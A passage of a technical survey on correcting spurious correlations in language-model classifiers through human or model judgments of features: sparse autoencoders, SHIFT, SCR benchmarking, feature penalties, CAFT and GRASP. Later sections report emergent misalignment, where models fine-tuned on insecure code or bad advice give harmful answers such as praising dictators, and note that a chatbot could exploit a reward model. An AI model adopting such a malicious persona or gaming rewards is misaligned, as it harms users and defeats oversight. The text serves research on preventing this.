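Suppose a text describes Sweden as a failure, and the model gives it a hate score of 0.6. The score is 0.5 without "failure", 0.2 without "Sweden" and 0.1 without both. "Failure" adds 0.1 whether or not "Sweden" is present, so the interaction is zero and the model treats the words separately. An annotator could ask for a lower score for "Sweden" and a stronger interaction. The penalty is the squared distance of each of these scores from its target, which is 0 if the score should fall and 1 if it should rise.

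Rules can also match synonyms. A loose match treats "depressing" as equivalent to "distressing" if BERT represents the two words similarly. For film reviews, this raised the number of matching texts from 1,308 to 1,737, and the share with the correct label fell only from 94.2% to 91.7%.

The results were worse for hate speech. In one task, loose matching raised the number of matched texts from 329 to 370, but the share with the correct label fell from 75.1% to 69.2%. If the loose matches include all the strict ones, only about 9 of the 41 additional texts had the correct label. Yao and colleagues were therefore right to use strict matches for labels in their main experiments, and loose matches only for advice about scores.

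Three computer science students wrote the explanations. For a model trained on HatEval, a hate speech dataset, they wrote 34 in 80 minutes after reading 212 Gab posts. The table shows BERT-Large's F1 scores on the new source.

| Correction | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Music reviews to film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 41.9% | 87.7% |
| Same time spent labelling texts | 40.7% | 45.0% | 88.5% |
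| Advice about scores | 37.5% | 45.7% | 89.4% |
| Advice and labels from the rules | 46.1% | 52.2% | 90.3% |
| Labels for all texts in the new training set | 52.5% | 53.8% | 94.4% |

When used for both advice and labels, explanations made better use of people's time than ordinary labelling. But much of the gain came from the labels rather than from correcting the word scores. In a separate test with the smaller BERT-Base, the rules' labels alone raised F1 on the two hate speech tasks to 45.1% and 49.0%. Adding the advice raised it only to 46.6% and 51.1%.

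The advice did more for fairness. Yao and colleagues measured differences in false positives on template sentences, using the same formula as FPED. On the two hate speech tasks, advice alone reduced the total difference for both BERT-Large and another language model, RoBERTa-Base. Adding the labels raised RoBERTa's total above its original value, from 61.6 to 97.8 on one task and from 43.8 to 77.5 on the other. This may be because the rules for hate speech supplied only "hateful" labels. If many of the matching texts named a group, the new training data would again have linked group names to hate.

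Penalties also slow training, because the program has to compute attribution scores during it. Liu and Avci's network took 30 minutes to train with the penalty instead of one minute, or six minutes with a coarser approximation. For Yao and colleagues, a training step took about 50 seconds with the penalty and 30 without it. BERT-Large, the largest model in these experiments, is small compared with current language models, so the results do not establish that penalties would be practical or effective on those. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) re-examines whether explanations based on input words can make hate speech detection fairer.

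## Can people remove unwanted features from a language model?

FIND asked people to judge the 30 features of a small convolutional network. A language model has thousands of internal quantities, and most respond to several unrelated patterns, so a person can rarely tell by looking at one whether it matters for a task. Researchers get around this by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's activations as combinations of features that are easier to read. A person can then mark the irrelevant features, and the developers disable them and refit the classifier.

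### Why single neurons are hard to judge

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. A neuron here means one position in that list. Neurons are usually polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to many patterns. The usual explanation is that the model has to represent more patterns than it has neurons, so it gives each pattern a direction, which is a fixed combination of neurons, and these directions overlap.

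In an invented model with two neurons and three patterns, female pronouns have the direction (1, 0), hospital terms have (0, 1), and sports terms have (0.6, 0.8). A text with sports terms at strength 2 produces the activation (1.2, 1.6). The first neuron would also have the value 1.2 for a text with pronouns at strength 1.2, so a person who looked at texts that activate this neuron would find both pronouns and sports. Disabling it would remove the pronouns, but it would also change the sports text's activation to (0, 1.6), which the rest of the model would process as hospital terms.

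### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard design as:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation x into a much longer list h, with ReLU replacing negative values with zero. Each entry of h is the strength of one feature. The second line is the decoder, which computes an approximation of x from those strengths. Each column of W_D is the direction of one feature, and b_E and b_D are constants.

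Training minimises the loss L, which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the sum of all feature strengths. The second term is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, so that only a few features describe any one activation. The columns of W_D must keep a fixed length, since the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the penalty by using tiny strengths and long columns.

In the invented model, the autoencoder can rebuild the sports text (1.2, 1.6) perfectly in two ways. It can combine pronouns at strength 1.2 with hospital terms at 1.6, for a total of 2.8, or it can use the sports feature alone at strength 2. The penalty favours the second description, which is the correct one.

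Training an autoencoder requires no labels, but it does require a lot of computation, and a person still has to work out what each feature means by reading the texts that activate it most. The reconstruction is also imperfect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activation as:

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x), summed over every feature i

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and ε is what the autoencoder failed to capture. In a 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues report that this error accounts for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. They leave ε in place when they disable a feature, so the new activation is x − fᵢ(x)vᵢ. Keeping ε avoids damaging the model, but it also keeps any information about gender that ε contains, and nobody can inspect that information.

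In a study by Marks and colleagues, crowd workers found features from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, significantly easier to interpret than its neurons. There were also fewer features than neurons to read. On a test of whether the model picks the right verb form ("has" or "have"), about 100 features accounted for most of its performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. For Gemma-2-2B, a model with roughly two billion parameters, the numbers were 500 features and 50,000 neurons. These counts favor the features, because they treat each error term as one item although it is a list of numbers.

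### SHIFT step by step

Marks and colleagues use these features to correct classifiers, with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). SHIFT resembles FIND, but it can disable features in any layer of the language model, so the later layers compute their values from the altered activations.

1. Developers run a language model on labelled texts and train a classifier on its activations.
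2. A program calculates which autoencoder features affect the classifier's predictions most.
3. A person inspects each of these features and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
4. The developers set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. Optionally, they refit the classifier on the same training data.

The second step measures causal effect. For one text and one feature with strength a, the effect is

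effect = m(with a set to 0) − m(unchanged)

where m is −log p and p is the probability of the correct label. A positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. The program sums the effects over all tokens of a text, averages over the texts, and keeps features whose average effect is large in either direction.

Calculating each feature's effect exactly would require a separate run of the model for every feature. A gradient gives a quick estimate for all features at once, −a × ∂m/∂a, but like the gradients for marked words, it can be far off when the classifier is already confident. Suppose the log-odds of "nurse" are 1 + 2a and the "she" feature has strength a = 2. Removing the feature lowers the probability of "nurse" from 0.993 to 0.731, so its natural logarithm falls by 0.31. The gradient estimates a fall of only 0.03. Marks and colleagues therefore average the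 gradient over ten strengths between zero and the actual value, as in integrated gradients, which gives a much closer estimate of 0.36 here.

In the third step, the person sees the texts that activate a feature most strongly and the words that the feature makes the language model more likely to produce. The texts come from a large general collection, so this step needs no more labelled data.

The main novelty of SHIFT is that it needs no data in which the spurious signal and the intended one predict different labels. Kirichenko and colleagues' refit, for example, depends on finding enough biographies of male nurses and female surgeons to balance the groups. FIND did not use a balanced set, but its training data included some of these biographies. Marks and colleagues wanted a method that works even when there are none, which can happen if the texts of each class come from a different source.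 They also mention the concern that, when language models are trained on human approval, "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is desirable" may fit the training labels equally well.

### The test on professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on *Bias in Bios*. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

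The researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The program selected 67 features for the Pythia classifier, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. For the Gemma classifier, the program selected 46 features, and the researchers judged 43 of them irrelevant.

The table shows percent accuracy on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer would be right as a guess at the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female. The ideal value for "Gender" is 50.

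| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features disabled | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons disabled, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features disabled, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
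| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with refitting | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With refitting, SHIFT matched the overall accuracy of classifiers trained on balanced data. Its worst-group accuracy was within three percentage points of theirs on Pythia and almost equal to theirs on Gemma. SHIFT's classifiers achieved this without any male nurses or female professors in their training data. SHIFT also beat the concept bottleneck, a rival method that gives the classifier only measures of how similar the model's representation of a text is to various concepts.

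The comparison with neurons is the best evidence that the autoencoder was necessary. Almost none of the neurons were interpretable, so Marks and colleagues gave up on having people judge them and used the balanced data, which SHIFT does not need, to pick the neurons that contributed most to the classifier's use of gender. Disabling these neurons helped the Pythia classifier a little and made the Gemma classifier worse than the original. According to Marks and colleagues, the neurons that carried gender were also useful for recognising the profession.

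### What refitting and human judgment added

Refitting the classifier raised profession accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on Pythia and by 19 on Gemma. It raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points on Pythia and by 42.9 on Gemma. So for Gemma, disabling features removed the reliance on gender, but the classifier became accurate only after the refit.

The Gemma scores also suggest that the refit corrected a lean towards one profession, which was a side effect of masking. The four groups are equally large, so a worst-group accuracy of 50% is compatible with the other scores only if that group was either the male nurses or the female professors and the other of the two scored about 99%. Reliance on gender would have lowered both scores, so the classifier must instead have leaned towards one profession, which new constants can correct.

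The refit used the original training set, in which gender predicted the label perfectly. Hill and colleagues found that refitting on unbalanced data does not alone weaken a spurious correlation, so any usable gender signal left in the activations could have brought the bias back. Gender accuracy stayed close to 50%, so the refitted classifier made little use of such a signal, though this doesn't prove that the language model had stopped encoding gender.

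It is harder to tell how much human judgment contributed. Disabling random features had almost no effect, but this is a weak control. Pythia's autoencoders have 64 times as many features as an activation has numbers, and only a few are active on any text, so most random choices change nothing. The people chose from a short list that the program had already made, and they disabled 82% of the 67 features listed for Pythia and 93% of the 46 listed for Gemma. A better control would have disabled every feature on each list and then refitted the classifier.

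Marks and colleagues compared their own choices with an automatic selection that used the balanced data to find the features most responsible for the use of gender. The two did about equally well on Pythia, although SHIFT's worst-group accuracy was higher, and the automatic selection did slightly better on Gemma. They conclude that people's choices were close to the best possible. But the two methods could hardly have produced very different results, because both removed the same number of features from the same short list. At least 43 of the 55 features removed from Pythia had to be the same, as did at least 40 of the 43 removed from Gemma.

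The researchers who judged the features had also built the training set and knew that gender was the problem. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that other annotators might label features differently.

### Would deleting words have worked as well?

*SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a replication on the Alignment Forum, shows that the task was easier than it looks. Ten of the 55 Pythia features came from the embedding, the model's first step, where each activation depends on a single token, so they can hardly represent anything more abstract than particular words. The table shows the results of disabling only some features, without refitting.

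| Features disabled in Pythia-70M | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 from the embedding | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |

The ten embedding features accounted for most of SHIFT's effect, so deleting the words themselves might work as well. With pronouns and gendered titles removed from the biased training set, a classifier on layer 1 of Pythia-70M reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on its worst group, about the same as SHIFT with refitting. On another model, even a classifier that used only the embeddings reached 92.7%.

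Whether deleting words matches SHIFT depends on the layer. Marks and colleagues' classifier used layer 4, where deleting words gave 86.5%, clearly less than the 93.1% from SHIFT with refitting. But a developer can choose layer 1, so this gives SHIFT little advantage.

Deleting words helped De-Arteaga and colleagues much less, but they worked with 28 occupations. Professors and nurses write about such different things that a classifier can easily tell them apart once the pronouns are gone. The replication therefore shows a weakness in the test more than in SHIFT. It recommends trying SHIFT on concepts that no word list could capture, such as the difference between a correct answer and a flattering one.

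Disabling the 45 features from later layers raised accuracy from 61.9% to 84%. This is weak evidence that SHIFT can do more than delete words, because a feature in a later layer may still respond mainly to "she". SHIFT's clearer advantage over word deletion, which FIND shares, is that people can discover a spurious correlation that nobody suspected.

### Replacing the person with a program

Inspecting features by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of autoencoders, so Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test, spurious correlation removal (SCR), as part of their benchmark SAEBench. A program trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which the professors are male and the nurses are female. It then trains a second classifier, or probe, to predict gender, and ranks the autoencoder's features by how much they contribute to this probe. It sets the top features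 to zero and measures how accurately the first classifier predicts profession on balanced data.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, give the score as:

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the accuracy of the biased classifier, A_abl is its accuracy after the features are disabled, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the correction worked as well as training on balanced data. By this formula, the human-guided SHIFT results without refitting would score 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma. With refitting, both would score 1.0.

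Replacing the person with a probe changes what the experiment tests. The probe needs gender labels, which coincide with the profession labels in the biased data, so the program also needs texts in which the two do not coincide. SHIFT was attractive mainly because it did not need such texts. SCR measures whether an autoencoder collects a known concept in a few features, but not whether a person would recognise one that was not known in advance.

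A language model can interpret features in place of a person. In another SAEBench test, a language model reads texts that activate a feature, describes the feature, and then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. In SHIFT, a language model could use such descriptions to decide whether each feature is relevant to the task, without any gender labels.

### Which autoencoders isolate the unwanted feature?

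Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and mostly compared their results when 20 features were disabled. On Gemma-2-2B, the standard design above did worse than all the others. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and specific features at the same time, did best at the usual levels of sparsity. This advantage did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M, possibly because small models represent professions and demographics less clearly.

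SCR scores fell for nearly every autoencoder design except Matryoshka when the autoencoders had 65,000 features instead of 4,000. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which one broad feature breaks up into several narrow ones, so that disabling 20 features removes a smaller part of the concept. But scores fell even when the researchers varied the number of disabled features, so that number does not fully explain the drop.

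Another possible cause is feature absorption. A feature for "starts with S" may respond to 95% of the words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%, because more specific features respond to those words instead. Human feedback could fail for the same reason. A person could correctly identify a feature for female pronouns and disable it, but some of the pronouns could still influence the model through other features.

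Good reconstruction does not guarantee a good score on spurious correlation removal (SCR). *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) compares standard sparse autoencoders with ones trained to preserve the language model's predictions. The ones trained to preserve predictions had notably lower SCR scores, even though both kinds preserved the predictions about equally well.

Gadgil and colleagues combined eight autoencoders in two ways. In naive bagging, all eight learn from the same activations but start from different random parameters. In boosting, each new autoencoder learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. The table compares both methods with a single autoencoder that has as many features as the eight combined. Each score is the average of five runs on Pythia-70M with 20 features disabled.

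| Method | Professor or nurse | Architect or journalist | Surgeon or psychologist | Attorney or teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large autoencoder | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Naive bagging | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Boosting | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.029 |

Boosting had the highest average for every pair of professions, though its confidence intervals always overlapped with those of the large autoencoder. Bagging did worst. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging produces many similar gender features, so disabling 20 leaves others active.

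Even the best of these scores means that the correction closed less than 7% of the gap to a classifier trained on balanced data, while SHIFT closed 86% of it on the same model and pair of professions. SHIFT disabled 55 features from several parts of the model, including the embedding. Gadgil and colleagues disabled 20, all in layer 4, where information about gender may already be spread over many features. The number and location of the disabled features seem to matter far more than whether developers use one autoencoder or eight.

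### Is the automatic test reliable?

David Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, later audited its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin first ran SCR five times on one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. The average score was 0.174 with ten features disabled and 0.351 with 500. Scores varied randomly between runs, so comparing single runs of two autoencoders is meaningful only if their scores differ by at least 0.031 with ten features disabled, or 0.086 with 500.

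He also tracked four autoencoders during training. With 500 features disabled, their SCR scores fell as training went on, as though training made them worse. With ten disabled, two of the four scores fell.

His third check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so he could measure how well 35 trained autoencoders had recovered them. Better autoencoders tended to have higher SCR scores with ten features disabled (a rank correlation of 0.65), but lower scores with 500 disabled (−0.64). He also built a perfect autoencoder by copying in the true features. Even with ten features disabled, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

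This may be because SCR disables a fixed number of features. If a perfect autoencoder represents the spurious signal with a single feature, disabling nine more cannot help and may remove useful information. A person using SHIFT can stop after disabling one.

Chanin advises against using SCR to evaluate autoencoders, although his second and third checks relied on one language model and on artificial data. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), which appeared three months later, still uses SCR to evaluate autoencoders for language models with some of their weights removed.

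His criticism concerns SCR as a measure of autoencoder quality, so it doesn't affect the original SHIFT results. But some of the other research he cites raises problems for any method that relies on people to judge these features. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features, so a second autoencoder might give people a different list to judge. Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2026 that autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on several tests, including one in which a language model describes the features. A readable description may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that the model actually uses the feature.

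### A larger model

Most of these experiments used models with at most about two billion parameters. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used Gemma-2-9B, which has about nine billion. They also corrected the language model's own associations instead of a classifier built on top of it. They asked whether one can remove stereotypes about names, professions and education without making the model unable to recognise demographic groups.

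They selected features either by causal effect on the output, as SHIFT does, or by correlation with the demographic group. Disabling features with a large causal effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise which group a name suggested. The bias was therefore at least partly separate from the ability to recognise groups in this model. For stereotypes about education, selection by correlation worked better, and no single way of ranking features found every kind of bias. SHIFT would have shown its user only the features with a large causal effect, which were not the best ones to disable for education.

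## Can unwanted features be kept out during training?

FIND and SHIFT correct a classifier after it has learned a shortcut. Developers can also apply judgments about features during training. They can penalise a classifier for relying on unwanted features, block those features while fine-tuning a language model, or build a classifier that uses only named concepts, so that people can delete the ones they reject.

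### Penalising reliance on a feature

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, train a logistic classifier on the activations of the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct. They use a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features to describe what those activations contain. They first train the autoencoder on about 711,000 chatbot queries, then adapt it to the texts of each task, training features that never respond to those texts to represent what the other features miss.

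People write guidelines on what is relevant to the task, but only GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, examines the features. It reads the ten passages that activate each feature most, summarises them, and rates the feature's relevance as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". In the paper's main text, a feature with a clear meaning is unwanted if it is rated anything other than "Yes", but in the appendix, only if it is rated below "Probably".

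Many of the published ratings look sensible. For a detector of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini rated a feature for finding someone's home address relevant and a feature for the word "According" irrelevant. One rating for a model that judges helpfulness is more doubtful. The feature responded to passages about a Japanese mayonnaise, the video game *Diablo II* and Tina Turner's autobiography. GPT-4o-mini summarised the passages as references to diverse cultural items and rated the feature relevant. But they mostly share names and titles, which unhelpful answers contain too.

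The classifier then learns from altered activations with an additional penalty:

x₊ = x − ReLU(x W₋) W₋ᵀ

L = CE(y, f(x₊)) + β ‖θ W₋‖₁

Each column of W₋ is the direction of one unwanted feature. The first line subtracts those features from the activation x wherever they are active. In the second line, CE is the usual label error and θ holds the classifier's weights. The product θW₋ measures how far the weights point along each unwanted direction. The penalty adds up the absolute values of the entries in θW₋, and β sets its strength.

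An invented example with two-number activations shows why subtracting unwanted features may not be enough. Suppose the autoencoder keeps only the strongest feature for each text (the real one keeps 20). The judge marks the "she" feature, with direction (1, 0), as unwanted but misses the "husband" feature, with direction (0.8, 0.6). The classifier has weights (2, 1) and predicts "nurse" when the weighted sum is positive.

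A biography that mentions a husband has the activation (0.8, 0.6). Its strongest feature is "husband", so the program subtracts nothing, and the text adds 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2 to the total. The penalty on "she" is 2β. If training lowers the first weight to zero to avoid the penalty, the same text adds only 0.6. The penalty therefore also weakens features that resemble the ones the judge marked, which can include relevant features. For example, if nursing terms have the direction (0.6, 0.8), their contribution falls from 2.0 to 0.8.

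Unlike an ordinary refit after masking, the penalty discourages the classifier from using such proxies. It still guarantees less than removal does, as with the penalties on words.

### Did the penalty improve the classifiers?

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The first was to detect harmful requests among 2,853 real chatbot queries, 7.33% of them harmful. The second was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. The third was to distinguish pneumonia from upper respiratory infections in doctor-patient conversations. For the first two tasks, the training and test data came from different collections.

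The table shows percent F1 for the positive class, averaged over six runs. All the classifiers stopped training when their validation scores stopped improving.

| Classifier | Harmful requests | Reward modelling | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further correction | 41.0 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
| Best rival method on each task | 44.8 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| Unwanted features subtracted, no penalty | 40.8 | 67.5 | 64.1 |
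| Unwanted features subtracted, with penalty | 50.4 | 72.4 | 68.2 |

Subtraction alone barely changed F1 on harmful requests and lowered it on reward modelling. With the penalty, F1 was higher than with subtraction alone, by 9.6 points on harmful requests and 4.9 points on reward modelling. These differences are much larger than the variation between runs, but the diagnosis result is much less certain because its standard deviation was 6.1 points.

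The experiments show less about the judgments themselves. Wu and colleagues describe no control that penalised randomly chosen features. If GPT-4o-mini marks many thousands of features as unwanted, the penalty restrains the classifier's weights in almost every direction, and some of the gain could come from smaller weights overall. Ordinary weight regularisation reached only 42.7 on harmful requests, which suggests that smaller weights don't explain the whole gain, but penalising an equal number of random features would have been a better test.

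The rival methods were general techniques such as dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, and none used feedback on words. The results therefore do not show whether penalizing learned features works better than penalizing word attributions, as Ross and colleagues and Liu and Avci did.

The corrected reward model beat the best rival by only about one point. The researchers also did not use it to train a chatbot, which would be a harder test because the chatbot could learn to exploit any irrelevant signal that the reward model still used.

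The classifier in this method takes altered activations as input instead of a list of feature strengths, which may be an advantage on new data. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on autoencoder features still generalise substantially worse to other sources than classifiers trained on the original activations.

### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

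A penalty on the last layer leaves the language model unchanged. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) for cases where developers train the language model itself. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, describe CAFT as removing labelled concept directions from the activations during fine-tuning.

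For a direction v of length one, the standard projection is:

x′ = x − (v · x) v

Projecting several perpendicular directions out of an activation x gives x′ = x − VVᵀx, where the columns of the matrix V are those directions. The later layers receive x′ instead of x. For example, projecting the direction (1, 0) out of the activation (2, 1) leaves (0, 1).

The gradients show why the model has to learn a solution that does without v. Suppose the next layer computes s = w · x′ and training adjusts w directly. The gradient is:

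∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂s) x′

Since x′ has no component along v, neither does the gradient, so training cannot change how strongly w responds to v. The gradient that passes back to earlier layers is:

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂x′ − (v · ∂L/∂x′) v

When developers project an unwanted concept's direction, v, out of a layer's activations during training, the gradient passed back to earlier layers also has no component along v. Training therefore doesn't push those layers to increase their activation along v, and it can reduce the label error only through other directions. A later layer could still recompute the concept from those directions, so developers may need to repeat the projection at several layers.

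FIND's mask blocks gradients for the same reason, but FIND keeps its feature extractor frozen. CAFT updates the language model's own weights while the concept is removed.

Subtracting a fixed amount of v does not have the same effect, because the gradient along v passes through x′ = x − cv unchanged and the model can learn to add cv back. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which such steering during fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt suspected that the model had learned to compensate, though they had only one run for each condition.

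### Does blocking prevent unwanted generalisation?

Researchers have mainly tested this kind of blocking on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, for instance by praising dictators. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

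Gilligan-Lee and colleagues interpret this as a spurious correlation. Every training example combines the task of writing insecure code with the character of a malicious author. Fine-tuning cannot separate the two, so the model takes on the character in other conversations too.

Nadaf looked for this character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf then selected the main directions of that difference for blocking.

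The table shows the share of answers that a language model judged to be harmful but coherent, after fine-tuning on bad advice.

| Correction | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| Random directions blocked throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Speaker directions blocked throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |

When Nadaf instead projected the speaker directions out of a model that had already learned from the bad advice, only 36% of the harmful answers disappeared. This is direct evidence that timing can matter, although, unlike FIND and SHIFT, that test did not refit the model after the projection. The study used only one language model, and its random directions matched the real ones in number but not in how much of the activations they carried, so blocking the real ones may have disturbed the model more.

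Blocking also removed the behaviour the model was supposed to learn. The model's score for giving bad advice in the training subject fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice in one subject may be part of the same disposition as being harmful in general. For a surgeon-or-nurse classifier, this would be like blocking gender and losing the ability to identify the occupation as well. The experiment therefore shows that blocking can stop unwanted generalisation, but not that it can do so while preserving the intended behaviour.

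### Blocking the change instead of the concept

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that CAFT removes the concept itself, although the language model may need it for legitimate purposes. They want to stop fine-tuning from creating a new reliance on the concept, while keeping whatever the model already knows. Their method is called GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns):

1. Developers fine-tune the model normally and record the change in each weight matrix, ΔW.
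2. A program finds the strongest pattern in each ΔW, which is the matrix uvᵀ made from its top singular vectors. The vector v gives the direction that the change reads, and u gives the direction that it writes.
3. The developers discard the changes and fine-tune again. At each step, they remove the pattern from the gradient g:

g′ = g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ

For example, if u and v are both (1, 0), the projection sets only the top-left entry of a two-by-two gradient to zero. Training can still change the other three weights, and the projection itself leaves the model's original weights in place.

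GRASP needs no labels for the unwanted concept, because it assumes that the strongest pattern is the spurious one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this works if the spurious signal is the same in every example, the task has many different parts, and the spurious signal produces much larger gradients than the task. The overlap between the pattern found and the true spurious pattern is then at least

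1 − 2m / (a√r)

minus an error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Here m is the size of the average task gradient, a is the strength of the spurious gradient, and r is the number of roughly equal parts in the task. If a is ten times m and r is 25, the bound is 0.96.

These conditions might not hold for a simple classifier. In a model that distinguishes surgeons from nurses, the strongest pattern could be the difference between the occupations, and blocking it would leave the model unable to do its task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers can inspect the pattern and use their knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it, which would bring human judgment back into the method.

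They compared GRASP with CAFT on a model with 32 billion parameters fine-tuned on insecure code. One version of CAFT finds its directions with principal component analysis and the other with a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the share of harmful answers, leaving out incoherent ones, and the share of code completions that were insecure, as the training task required. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

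| Training | Harmful answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, one epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, two epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

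The original model already wrote insecure code in 39.9% of cases. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that rate. The two versions of CAFT kept 83% and 88% of the increase, and GRASP kept 97% after three epochs. CAFT's scores appear to be those Casademunt and colleagues published, so differences in training set-up may explain part of the gap.

With the labelled direction, a second epoch of training brought back most of the harmful answers. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model finding other directions for the same character. A correction that holds after a short fine-tune may therefore fail after a longer one.

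A fairer comparison used the same directions for both kinds of blocking, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. Blocking activations lowered harmful answers from 2.7% to 1.3%, while GRASP lowered them to 0.5%. But the model with blocked activations followed the training task more closely, scoring 2.85 out of 5 compared with 2.28 for GRASP.

Their third test used real posts instead of artificial data. They fine-tuned the smaller model on financial advice from Reddit, in which 70% of the posts leaned to the political right. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP it rose only to 0.397, and with blocked activations to 0.459. The model trained with GRASP also gave financial answers that scored higher for substance than those of the ordinary fine-tuned model, 0.99 against 0.77 out of 5. However, the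 model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so this training made its advice worse with or without GRASP.

Nadaf's results seem to contradict GRASP. When he removed his speaker directions from the gradients instead of the activations, harmful answers hardly changed (26.6% compared with 26.7%). This may be because he found the directions by comparing activations, and they accounted for only 0.3% of the weight change in models that had become harmful. GRASP takes its directions from the weight change itself.

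Nadaf also tried directions based on weight changes. Blocking them reduced a probability-based measure of harmfulness by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for random directions, though the evidence was borderline. If this explanation is right, recognising a feature in the activations may not be enough for developers to know which weight changes to block.

### Classifiers with named concepts

Instead of searching for features after training, developers can give a network a layer in which every unit has a name. This design is a concept bottleneck, because the text's information has to pass through the named units to reach the output. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, build one for text as follows:

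1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.
2. A separate model turns every concept and text into a list of numbers, and the product of the two lists gives a score for how well they match.
3. A program sets the score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class than the text.
4. The language model and the concept layer learn to reproduce these scores.
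5. A final layer learns to predict the class from the concepts, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at zero.

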